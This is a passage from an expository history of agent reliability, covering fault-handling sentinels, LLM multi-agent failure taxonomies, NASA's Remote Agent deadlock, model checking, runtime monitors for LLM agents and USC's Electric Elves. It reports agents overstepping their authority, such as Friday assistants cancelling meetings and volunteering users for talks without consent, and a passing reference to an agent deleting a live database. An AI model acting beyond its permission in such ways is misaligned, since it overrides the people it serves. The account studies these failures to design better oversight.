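The alternative is a shared service that watches for failures. Hägg proposed this in 1996, with agents called sentinels that monitored a system and could exclude faulty agents, switch to another way of solving the problem or alert a human operator. Dellarocas and Klein (2000) wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that developers had to customise these sentinels for each application. Their own service used general knowledge of how each type of coordination fails, and Klein and Dellarocas (1999)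 compared it to a "coordination doctor".

In this "citizen" approach, each agent registers on arrival and gets a sentinel, which handles its messages much as a governor did in the electronic fish market. The sentinel also regularly checks that the agent is still running. If the agent has stopped, the sentinel removes it from the directory, tells its customer to find a replacement at once, and cancels or reassigns any work the agent had passed on to others. A separate service records each agent's reliability so that sentinels can filter out bids from unreliable ones. The agents need to handle only a few simple messages.

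Dellarocas and Klein simulated jobs with up to fifteen agents in four levels, and let agents die at random. When tasks were long, jobs done by self-protecting agents took six to seven times as long as they would have without any deaths. Jobs with sentinels took at most about twice as long. But when tasks were short and subcontractors scarce, the self-protecting agents did slightly better, because sentinels detected deaths promptly and so sent more customers looking for the few agents available.

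These tests covered only agent death, the easiest failure to define, on a network that never lost a message. On the internet, a slow reply can make a living agent look dead, and a sentinel that cancels its work would then cause the failure it was meant to repair. Sentinels can also become bottlenecks or die themselves. Klein and Dellarocas suggested giving each sentinel a sentinel of its own, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. They also noted that self-protection sometimes takes less work, because an agent that declines a task can say so at once, whereas a sentinel would have to discover the refusal.

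### The same failures in teams of language models

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of teams of language-model agents into fourteen types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 42 per cent of the failures they found came from problems with specification, 37 per cent from misalignment between agents, and 21 per cent from problems with checking the work.

Several types resemble the failures Tambe described. Unclear roles are like the orders that named no scout, and agents that withhold information or ignore teammates' input are like the commander who flew home. How common these are depends on the system. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to its own agents, withheld information accounted for only 0.8 per cent of failures and ignored input for 1.9 per cent. Repeating steps without progress accounted for 15.7 per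 cent. This resembles the helicopters' indefinite waiting, except that a language-model agent stuck in a loop keeps running up costs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems that includes runaway loops and exhausted budgets.

Other types of failure have no real counterpart among the helicopter pilots. A language-model agent may lose the earlier part of a conversation, or state one line of reasoning and act on another. This mismatch (13.2 per cent in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*) undermines Kaminka and Tambe's diagnosis, which infers what an agent believes from what it does. Agents may also fail to produce an answer in the required format. *MASLab* (2025) found that this caused more than half of one team's failures on a set of mathematics problems, but the team used a small, now old model.

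Agreement is also a less reliable sign of success in these teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents working in sequence passed on a confident estimate without checking whether any evidence supported it. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Still, they show why an agent that corrects itself by copying its teammates could make matters worse, especially if all of them run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

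Better instructions have not been enough to fix these problems. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that clearer roles and better orchestration helped too little in an early version of the study. Researchers have also returned to separate monitoring. *LumiMAS* (2025) monitors teams of language-model agents for failures such as withheld information, but its coverage of failures to check the work is limited. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a classification meant to help detect failures early. The classification draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so a monitor based on it would need testing on successful teams to measure how often it raises false alarms.

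STEAM's rules for starting a task would transfer fairly easily to language-model agents, because ordinary software can hold every agent back until all have confirmed. Its rule for ending a task is riskier, because an agent can mistake faulty output for success. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, 9.1 per cent of failures involved an agent approving faulty output. Under a joint commitment, that agent would announce that the goal had been achieved, and the rest of the team would stop work.

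## Proving that an agent will behave: NASA's Remote Agent and Gordon's learning rovers

Tambe's group discovered most of its coordination failures by watching simulated helicopters get stuck. In the late 1990s, NASA researchers tried to find such failures in advance by model checking, which searches every reachable state of a system's model to see whether a stated property always holds. They checked part of Remote Agent, which later controlled a spacecraft. The agent stopped in flight because of an error almost identical to one they had already found.

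### What NASA let the Remote Agent do

The spacecraft Deep Space 1 left Earth in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One was the Remote Agent, a control program developed by NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, explains that the Remote Agent could accept goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids over the next week and running the engine 90 per cent of the time.

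Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned goals into a schedule, using rules such as "point the camera at an asteroid before photographing it". The executive broke the schedule down into commands and checked their results. If a device had to stay on from noon until two o'clock but switched off at one, the executive would try to turn it back on. The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing the commands and sensor readings with a model of how each component should behave. If the executive could neither carry out a plan nor repair it, it tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

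During the experiment, the agent could command the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude control systems, and some power switches. A separate program carried all the agent's messages to the rest of the flight software. Ground controllers, or the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable the agent with a single command. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, say that this helped convince the mission's managers that controllers could easily regain control of the spacecraft.

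The managers also did not want the agent to switch off the camera, because they worried about the effect on temperatures. The team therefore simulated a fault that made the camera's switch seem stuck on throughout the main run, so the agent could not turn the camera off whatever it planned. This was regimentation, which the electronic fish market also used to stop agents from speaking out of turn.

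Bernard and colleagues argued that the Remote Agent posed the same kinds of risk as conventional flight software. Attitude control software, for example, also acts on the spacecraft's current state without waiting for an operator, and engineers trust it because they have tested it. The flight supported the comparison, but it also showed how much testing can miss.

### How the executive stopped

The agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. By 7:00 the next morning it had met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives. Ground staff then noticed that it had not carried out a command as expected. The executive had stopped, but the rest of the agent and the spacecraft were working normally.

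Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the cause. Two tasks, here called A and B, were running at the same time and woke each other with signals. Each signal also raised a counter, so that a busy task could find out later that it had missed one. With made-up counter values, the failure went like this:

1. A checks the counter for B's signals. It stands at 7, the value A last recorded, so A decides to sleep until a new signal arrives.
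2. Before A falls asleep, B sends a signal and the counter rises to 8. The signal has no effect, because A is still awake.
3. A goes to sleep without checking the counter again.
4. B waits for a signal from A, which A would send only after waking up.

This deadlock came from a race condition, a fault that appears only when two tasks act in a particular order. The programmers should have put A's check and the step that puts it to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

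Ground staff could still send the executive low-level commands, which they used to collect as much information as they could before ending the run. The team found the error by late that afternoon and soon wrote a correction. The mission's managers decided not to send it, because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. On Friday morning the agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the flaw still in place and met the remaining objectives.

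The agent also dealt correctly with all four faults that the team simulated, according to JPL. In one, it recognised that the fault was in a sensor rather than in the device the sensor was monitoring. In another, it responded to a stuck thruster by switching to a different set of thrusters, as described in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. The AI methods worked as their designers wanted, but a conventional programming error stopped them.

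This error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. The most realistic test equipment was scarce and could not run faster than real time, so on one such testbed the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. More tests might not have helped much, because testers do not control the order in which a computer switches between tasks, and thousands of runs can repeat the common orders without producing the one that triggers the error.

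### The same error, found two years earlier

In April and May 1997 a team at Ames had analysed part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the agent's code to a 500-line model of the lock table, which stops tasks from making conflicting demands. For example, a task that needs the camera to stay on locks that condition so that other tasks cannot turn the camera off. If the camera goes off anyway, a background program called the daemon should notice the mismatch between the lock table and the spacecraft's state and interrupt the tasks that depend on the camera.

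The team stated two properties. Every task must release its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must eventually stop. They wrote the second property as

□(property broken → ◇tasks informed),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Depending on the version of the model, SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in 20 seconds or less. When it finds a violation, it also produces the sequence of steps that leads there.

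The analysis revealed five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and one only made the program do some work twice. In one sequence, the daemon finds the lock table in order and no new events, but a condition fails just before it goes to sleep. The daemon then sleeps without responding to the failure. This error has the same structure as the deadlock in flight, and the team recommended the same fix, a critical section.

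Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the flight software still contained the error. The 1997 team was evaluating model checking and was not asked, or given the resources, to examine the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after that analysis had ended, in a different part of the system. A model-checking result applies only to the code that was modelled, so new code needs a new check. This was laborious in 1997, when building the model took about twelve person-weeks and the checking took about one week.

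After the failure, the Remote Agent team challenged colleagues at Ames to find the error using formal methods, without telling them where it was. The colleagues received the code on Friday and gave themselves until Monday, when the people who knew the answer would return. They knew only that the failure involved a handshake between a planner process and an executive process. One group read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to a second group without saying what it suspected. On Sunday morning the second group's model checker, Java PathFinder, found a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

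The search was only partly blind, because everyone involved knew there was an error to find. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped greatly to narrow the search. The weekend's work therefore shows that model checking can quickly confirm a well-founded suspicion. It is weaker evidence that the same people would have found the error in the whole executive if nothing had gone wrong. The Remote Agent team nevertheless wrote that the incident "provides a strong impetus for research on formal verification of flight critical systems".

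The second group had also simplified the code by hand. A counter that can rise forever gives a model infinitely many states, so the group made its counters return to 0 after 2. A task that missed exactly three signals would then detect no change. The group had not proved that every error in the original code would still appear after such simplifications. A later tool replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's recorded value equals the current one", and used an automatic logic checker to make sure the replacement was sound.

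### Two rovers and a lander

Bernard told the trade journalist John McHale that the Remote Agent could not learn. An agent that learns may change its own plans after engineers have checked them. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Diana Gordon (2000) asked how to keep guarantees valid when this happens. She was responding to Weld and Etzioni's call for agents that obey without doing damage, and she replaced Asimov's general law with specific properties that a program can test, such as "never delete a user's file".

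Her main example is a team exploring a planet. A far rover collects samples and data and hands them to an intermediary rover. The intermediary takes them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. Each machine has a plan with a few states. At every time step, all three choose an action permitted in their current state, observe what the others did and move to their next state. This is the lander's plan:

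| Lander's state | Actions it may take | Next state if the intermediary receives | Next state if the intermediary delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit or pause | Receiving if it transmitted, pausing if it paused | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

Each rover has two states. The far rover is either collecting or delivering, and the intermediary is either receiving or delivering. In its delivering state, the intermediary's only possible action is to deliver.

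To check the team, Gordon combines the three plans into a product plan. Each state of this plan gives the state of all three machines, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. A step is possible in the product plan only if all three plans allow it. For example, the team may start with the far rover collecting, the intermediary receiving and the lander transmitting. If the far rover then delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits, the team moves to the state (delivering, delivering, receiving).

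Gordon states two properties. First, the intermediary must never deliver while the lander transmits, since the lander might have trouble receiving new data while sending old data. In symbols, this is □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Second, if the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. Her model checker confirmed that the product plan satisfies both properties. In the joint state just reached, for instance, the intermediary can only deliver and the lander can only receive, so they cannot violate the first property.

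Now suppose the lander changes one transition. When it transmits while the intermediary is receiving, it stays in its transmitting state instead of moving to receiving. The same three actions now take the team to (delivering, delivering, transmitting), a state it could not reach before. There the intermediary can only deliver, but the lander may transmit again, which breaks the first rule. The two can also repeat these actions forever, so the lander may never receive anything, which breaks the second rule. Neither problem is visible in the lander's own plan, which only allows it to keep transmitting.

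### Which changes need a new check

A plan satisfies a property if every sequence of actions it allows satisfies that property. An agent that removes options from its plan can only make this set of sequences smaller, so any property the plan satisfied before still holds. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, nobody needs to check either rule again. But a plan that allows no sequences satisfies every rule, so Gordon warned that the learner must also make sure its plan is still useful. She was still working on an efficient way to do this.

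Adding possibilities can break any rule. Moving a condition from one transition to another may break only some rules. If a single agent moves the condition to a transition that already exists, or decides to stay in its present state when it would have left, it can't reach any new state or action, so a "never" rule still holds. An "eventually" rule may fail, because the agent may now be able to repeat some actions forever without making the required response.

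When each agent keeps a separate plan, even the guarantee for "never" rules no longer holds. The lander's change was of this kind, and it let the team reach a new joint state. The table gives Gordon's results for rules that held before the change. "One plan" means either a single agent's plan or one product plan that the whole team uses and changes.

| Change to the plan | "Never" rule, one plan | "Eventually" rule, one plan | Either rule, separate plans |
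|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or transition, or narrow a transition's condition | Still holds | Still holds | Still holds |
| Move a condition to an existing transition, or to staying put | Still holds | Check again | Check again |
| Add an action or transition, or widen a transition's condition | Check again | Check again | Check again |

Checking again takes a lot of computation because the product plan grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with 45 states each have 45³, or 91,125, joint states. A fourth agent raises this to about 4.1 million, and ten agents would have about 34 quadrillion. Gordon therefore designed methods that reuse the results of the previous check and examine only what a change could have affected.

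Gordon's most striking result is a speedup of about half a billion times. After an agent widened the condition on one transition in a product plan for three 45-state agents, checking the whole plan against an "eventually" rule took an average of 2,871 seconds, or about 48 minutes. Her fastest method took about six millionths of a second.

The fast method checks only the widened transition. It rejects any new action that would itself call for a response. If all the old actions there were responses, the new ones must be too. For example, if the lander always received on a certain transition, the method would reject a change that let it pause there instead, even if it was certain to receive later. A change that passes is safe, but half of the method's verdicts on these plans were false alarms.

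The full check also did more work, because it looked for every violation, found more than 12,000 on average, and had to run an extra search for each suspicious state. In another experiment, with a more general kind of change and no violations to find, Gordon's best method for "eventually" rules was about eight times faster than a full check, and her best method for "never" rules was about 230 times faster. These figures better indicate the ordinary benefit. The false alarms do little harm, because an agent can test many possible changes quickly and keep one that passes.

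All the timings came from randomly generated plans, so they do not show how often a real rover would need to check again. Gordon also left out deadlines and actions with uncertain results, both of which matter on another planet. Her framework allowed for repairing a plan that failed its check, but she did not work out how.

### Checking the decisions separately

Robots also have to move, and motion does not divide neatly into a few states. Engineers had often used hybrid automata, which combine discrete choices with continuous change. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) points out that these models scale poorly as the decisions become more complex. Many developers had already moved logical decisions into a separate component, and the paper presents a way to model-check that component and combine the result with a separate analysis of the continuous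 part. Willem Visser, who had worked on the analysis of the Remote Agent, also co-wrote *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* with Fisher, Pearce and colleagues.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft must turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. The checker lets any combination of sensor reports reach the agent, rather than simulating the weather or the other pilot, and tests whether the agent always decides to turn right when it believes an aircraft is coming towards it. Researchers at the University of Liverpool have checked an agent against a small part of the Rules of the Air in this way.

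The standing objection to such proofs is that they cover only the model and the stated property. If the radar misses the other aircraft, the agent never forms the belief that should make it turn, and it flies into that aircraft without violating anything the researchers proved. The model may also leave out the fault that matters, and Havelund and colleagues admitted that their hand-made simplifications might have done so. A reported violation is safer to trust than a report of no violations, because engineers can look for the violation in the real code. All five errors found in the 1997 model were also in the code.

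Supporters of verification reply that a proof narrows down the possible causes of a failure. If the verified aircraft hits something, investigators can concentrate on the sensors, the flight controls, the accuracy of the model and the wording of the rule, because they have much less reason to suspect that the agent chose wrongly given its beliefs. How much this helps depends on where failures usually start. The Remote Agent failed because events happened in an unlucky order, a kind of fault that model checking is much better at finding than testing is. If Replit's agent had deleted the live database because it mistook the contents for test data, a proof about its decisions would have been little help.

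### Checking language-model agents while they run

Language-model agents are much harder to verify with a model checker. An agent's next action depends on an enormous number of numerical parameters and on whatever text it has just read, so nobody can list all its states and transitions and search them. In 2025 and 2026 researchers have instead worked on runtime checking, in which separate software monitors the agent while it works. Examples include the *LumiMAS* monitor and the self-adjusting penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Stricter systems inspect each proposed action and block it if it breaks a rule.

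Monitoring takes much less computation than model checking, because the monitor follows only the sequence of actions that actually occurs. Suppose an office agent must not send anything outside the company after opening a confidential file. The monitor needs only two states, "not opened" and "opened", and blocks outgoing messages in the second.

"Eventually" rules are harder to monitor. If the lander has not yet received the data, it may still do so at the next step, so a monitor can never detect a violation unless the designer adds a deadline. In the Remote Agent's deadlock, the executive broke no prohibition but stopped acting, so a monitor that only blocked dangerous commands would have had nothing to block. A monitor with a ten-minute deadline for a certain command would have raised an alarm, much as the ground staff did when they noticed that something had not happened.

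Gordon had also considered using a runtime check to stop a single agent from taking a forbidden action, but she objected that this gives no assurance that the plan is still a good one without that action. The same problem arises when a monitor stops a language-model agent halfway through a job. If the agent has withdrawn money from one account and the monitor blocks the deposit into another, the accounts are wrong even though the monitor applied its rule correctly. Checking the whole plan in advance could reveal this, but only if the agent has committed to a plan in a form that software can read.

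A monitor can also have the kind of error that stopped the Remote Agent. Suppose two agents share a storage system, and the monitor lets an agent delete a copy of a file only if another copy exists. The first agent asks to delete the original, and the monitor finds the backup and approves. Before the deletion happens, the second agent asks to delete the backup, and the monitor finds the original and approves that too. Both agents have obeyed the rule, but no copy of the file remains after the two deletions. The fix is again a critical section, which prevents changes to either copy between the check and the deletion. A model checker could find this error before anyone used the system, because a monitor, unlike the language model it supervises, can be small enough to search completely.

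## Office assistants that acted without asking: the Electric Elves

When software blocks an agent's action, someone still has to decide what to do. The user is the obvious person to ask, but may be driving or away from the screen while other people wait. Tambe's group at the University of Southern California (USC) faced this problem in 2000, when its members began using assistants that could move their meetings and volunteer them for talks. The project, called the Electric Elves, became a long test of adjustable autonomy.

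### What the assistants did

The system went into use on 1 June 2000 at USC's Information Sciences Institute. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about fifteen agents, including personal assistants for nine people, each called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The other agents did jobs such as tracking visitors' flights and finding people with the right skills or interests. The agents coordinated through STEAM, the teamwork rules from the helicopter simulations. As far as Chalupsky and colleagues knew, no agent system had done routine work inside a human organisation before.

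Friday tracked its user's location using the user's calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday messaged the user's phone or handheld computer to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it start without the user. Friday passed the answer on to the other Fridays, which told their own users. If the user didn't answer, Friday had to decide what to do about the meeting itself.

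The agents also ran auctions to choose who would speak at the weekly research meeting. Each user's agent bid on whether the user was able and willing to present. According to USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace*, the agents considered who had gone longest without giving a talk. They picked a winner automatically in six of eight auctions, once when bids were in for only four of the nine users. The bid for one July winner listed the user as willing but not able to present.

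For lunch, the agents chose well-rated dishes from nearby restaurants and faxed the orders. The owner of a local Subway said he might have to start marketing to computers because the agents ordered so often.

### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains how Friday first decided when to act alone. The design followed that of CAP, an earlier meeting scheduler. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. It used the answers to learn two decision trees, each a series of questions that ends in a choice. One tree chose an action, and the other chose whether to ask the user first.

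Early tests went well, but Friday had no instructions for a user who did not reply, so it kept waiting while the other participants sat in the meeting room and heard nothing. The group therefore changed Friday to take the action that the first tree recommended if the user had not answered within five minutes. This version failed in several ways when the group ran it around the clock.

| What Friday did | What in the design caused it |
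|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | Friday had learned too broad a rule from its examples, and did not weigh the cost of a mistake |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting on behalf of David Pynadath | The time limit forced Friday to act, and it chose wrongly |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | Friday applied its rule correctly, but treated each delay separately and ignored the nuisance to everyone else |
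| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give | Friday had learned too broad a rule from a few examples, and the time limit made it act on that rule |

The time limit defeated the purpose of the second tree, which was to have Friday ask about decisions the user had not wanted it to make alone. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision anyway, in effect treating a busy user's silence as permission.

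Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle all these cases, but only with a very large amount of training data. The confidence thresholds of Maes and Horvitz would not have solved the problem either, because they determine whether an agent should ask, but not what it should do when nobody answers.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a plan called a transfer-of-control strategy, which lists who may make the decision, in what order and for how long. In their notation, A means the agent decides and H means the human does, so H(5)A means the agent gives the user five minutes to decide and then decides itself. When the original trees called for asking, they followed H, and the version with the time limit followed H(5)A.

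A strategy can also include D, an action that changes the arrangements with the rest of the team. For example, Friday might tell everyone that the meeting will start fifteen minutes late. This annoys people, but it gives the user longer to reply without keeping anyone waiting in the meeting room. Under the strategy HDA, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, and decides for itself if there is still no reply later.

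To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues gave a decision made at time *t* the value

*EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*),

where *EQ* is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control, and *W* is the cost of having made others wait until then. A strategy's expected utility is the average of this value over all the times when a decision might come, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. Each minute of waiting subtracts 1. The user has a 0.5 probability of answering after two minutes and otherwise never answers.

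| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts at once (A) | 4 − 0 | 4 |
| The agent waits up to five minutes, then acts (H(5)A) | 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (4 − 5) | 3.5 |
| The agent takes control back just after minute 2 | 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (4 − 2) | About 5 |
| The agent never takes control back, and waiting costs stop rising after an hour (H) | 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (0 − 60) | −26 |

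Asking is a good idea here, but waiting up to five minutes for an answer is worse than not asking at all, because no answer will come after minute 2 and the extra waiting does harm.

Friday may also be able to postpone the meeting at the start, which lowers utility by 1 but removes the penalty for waiting during the next fifteen minutes. If it postpones, asks, and takes control back just after minute 2, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1, or 6. If postponing lowers utility by 3, the result is only 4, and Friday should ask without postponing. If the agent's own decision is worth 9 instead of 4, Friday should act at once without asking, because that gives 9, while the best strategy that includes asking gives 7.5, or 8.5 if postponing lowers utility by only 1.

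Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in every situation. This mattered in the office because response times varied widely. They estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a Palm handheld, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If a reply is equally likely at any moment, about 63 per cent of replies from the workstation would arrive within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of those from the handheld. Under H(5)A, the agent would therefore usually wait five minutes and then make the decision itself when users were away from their desks.

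If the harm from delay grows at a constant rate and the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting until the user replies. With the same values as before and a user who replies at random after an average of five minutes, waiting is worth 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 4 for acting. After twenty minutes without an answer, the expected further wait is still five minutes, so the comparison is the same. The agent should take control back only if each further minute of delay starts to do more harm, as it does when a roomful of people grows impatient, or if continued silence makes a reply less likely.

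Scerri and colleagues worked out values for meetings like their own, assuming that waiting costs grew exponentially.

| Situation | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | About −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting in which the user is passive, user away from the department | 14.6 | About −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

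The ranking of the options is more informative than the enormous negative numbers, which come from the exponential formula and shouldn't be taken literally. Asking with no limit is always the worst option. Postponing the meeting helps slightly when the user is likely to answer soon, but is a waste when the user is probably out of reach.

### The replacement in daily use

To choose a strategy for each situation, the group used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards and penalties. A standard algorithm then finds the action with the highest expected total reward for every state. This method takes whole sequences of actions into account, which the decision trees could not do.

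The model for a meeting had 2,800 states, each combining facts such as the user's location, the time until the meeting and any reply from the user. Friday gained reward if the meeting went ahead, and more if its user attended. It lost reward for making people wait, for rescheduling and for contacting the user, and the penalty for contact was larger by phone than on a workstation. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, which prevented Friday from delaying a meeting fifty times, as it had done before.

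Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting behaviour. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent at the starting time, it waits. Five minutes later it postpones the meeting by fifteen minutes on its own authority.

Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated any of the four serious failures after this change. A wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. One long delay carried a smaller penalty than many short ones. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members also sent far fewer emails to say they would be late.

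This evidence comes from the system's builders, who were also its users. They did not run the two designs side by side, and they acknowledged that users' subjective opinions made it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one. The published counts also differ. Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128 monitored meetings, of which the agents rescheduled 230 and people rescheduled 55. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 and say that most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled. On either count the agents usually moved at least as many meetings as people did, but neither count shows how many of those changes were right.

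In experiments on the model, Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for rescheduling and found that Friday asked its user more often at first, then less often. The agent can safely reschedule without asking when the penalty is small and safely rule rescheduling out when it is large, so it needs the user's judgement most when the penalty is in between.

With the settings used in the office, small errors made little difference to Friday's behaviour. But when the researchers tried other values for holding a meeting without the user, some small changes greatly altered how often Friday asked, delayed or announced that its user was not coming. Someone moving the system to another workplace therefore could not assume that rough estimates would be good enough.

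Some decisions did not need an MDP. The auctions for speakers followed much the same pattern each week, so the group tried replacing the auction MDP with three lines of code that implemented the strategy HA. On the records of three auctions, the two versions would have closed the bidding within hours of each other.

The method was also weak when Friday's information about its user was wrong. An MDP assumes that the current state is known, and Friday used location as a rough guide to whether the user meant to attend. The model treated a user who was away from the department shortly before a meeting as unlikely to arrive on time. If the receiver reported an old position, or the user had arranged to join by telephone, Friday could calculate correctly and still postpone a meeting that should have started. To prevent this, the agent would have to allow for being wrong about the current state,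 not just estimate the harm from each action more accurately.

### Constraints that users could set

Some users wanted to control particular decisions, whatever the calculation recommended. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) responded to Weld and Etzioni's call for safe agents by presenting a way to give users this control. They argued that people may want guarantees beyond the designer's idea of the best balance between asking and acting.

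Users could set four kinds of constraint, forbidding or requiring either a state or an action. Some users forbade Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime. Others forbade it to do anything except ask in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would answer. Users entered these rules by choosing features of the situation from a form, so they did not have to estimate probabilities or costs.

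Friday must have no chance of reaching a forbidden state, so it has to avoid any action that might eventually lead to one. Suppose one rule requires Friday to ask its user during the five minutes before a meeting, and another forbids it to interrupt a lecture. If a lecture runs into those five minutes, Friday has no permitted action. The algorithm therefore forbids that state too, and works backwards to forbid earlier actions that could lead to it. Friday then has to settle the question before the lecture, if it can.

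Friday first avoids everything forbidden, then satisfies as many requirements as it can, and only then maximizes expected utility. If the rules conflict, the algorithm can identify the conflict so that Friday can tell the user. The design uses expected utility for ordinary trade-offs, such as fifteen minutes of one person's time against fifteen minutes of another's, and constraints for limits that no benefit can override. Weld and Etzioni had found these two approaches hard to reconcile.

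Suppose a user requires Friday to get an answer before the meeting is settled, and Friday can keep asking indefinitely. The algorithm counts this requirement as unsatisfied because no fixed number of attempts guarantees an answer, even though the chance of getting one may approach certainty.

Scerri and colleagues tested the constraints by combining ten written by different users. These ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model and cut the time needed to work out Friday's behaviour by 28 per cent. In a larger version, they cut it by 53 per cent. The constraints sped up planning because they left fewer possibilities to examine, although safety rules often slow a planner down.

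However, no individual user was able or willing to write ten constraints, so each person's list covered less than the combined one. A rule against cancelling meetings without permission would have prevented both wrong cancellations, and a similar rule about presentations would have protected Tambe. The fifty delays would have been harder to prevent this way. Each delay was harmless by itself, so a user would have had to foresee the problem and limit the number of delays.

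The group proved that the algorithm obeys the constraints. But if Friday wrongly infers that its user is in the office, it may apply a rule meant for the office and ask a question that nobody sees.

### Problems that nobody had planned for

The researchers had set out to control wrong decisions, but agents that worked as intended also caused problems. Friday posted its user's location on a web page, which saved people from hunting for one another but left users feeling that they had lost some privacy. Users also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch.

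The agents could also leak the importance ratings attached to meetings. Friday needed these ratings to decide whether to delay a meeting, but people don't usually tell a colleague that his meeting ranks below someone else's. Keeping the ratings secret might not be enough, since a colleague whose meetings are always the ones to move can guess the rating.

Another difficulty was that the agents' behaviour could change without warning. The group kept the system running for months but interrupted it for bug fixes and improvements. Maes had argued that people learn to trust an agent by watching it over time, but what they learn about one version may not hold for the next. A user who has learned when Friday will ask may wrongly rely on it to ask after the software changes.

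Some users used their agents as an excuse. A person who wants to postpone a meeting or avoid giving a talk can let the software do it and claim to have had no part in the decision. Shneiderman had warned that talk of autonomous agents would encourage people to blame the computer. Better information about how the agent works would not necessarily stop this, because the user benefits from the confusion about who made the decision.

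Some users also changed their habits to suit the software, arriving a minute or two early in case Friday concluded from a location sensor that they were late and postponed the meeting. This is modest evidence for Lanier's claim that people adapt themselves to an agent's crude model of them.

### The Travel Elves and DEFACTO

DARPA, which had helped pay for the project, also wanted to use the Elves. The office version needed detailed calendar information and access to internal services, which raised privacy problems at a defence agency. The developers therefore built the Travel Elves, which ran entirely outside the organisation and reached travellers through mobile phones and other wireless devices. The system monitored trips and could, for example, fax a hotel when a guest's flight was late.

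This looked easier to deploy, but *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) reports that things at DARPA "did not go exactly as planned". That article and Tambe's retrospective on the office system both appeared in AI Magazine's *Vol. 29 No. 2*, an issue about what had gone wrong in AI projects and why. Researchers rarely publish such accounts, and these came from a project that the press had covered enthusiastically.

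Moving the agents outside the organisation reduced their need for private data but left them dependent on public websites. Chalupsky and colleagues had already found that even a small change in a page's layout could break the software that extracted information from it. They therefore had the software learn what correct data usually looked like. Many street addresses, for example, begin with a number followed by a capitalised word. If newly extracted addresses stopped fitting the usual patterns, the software could detect the fault and try to repair itself. This kind of check can't detect a wrong flight time in the right format, so an agent using that time may send the wrong message to the hotel.

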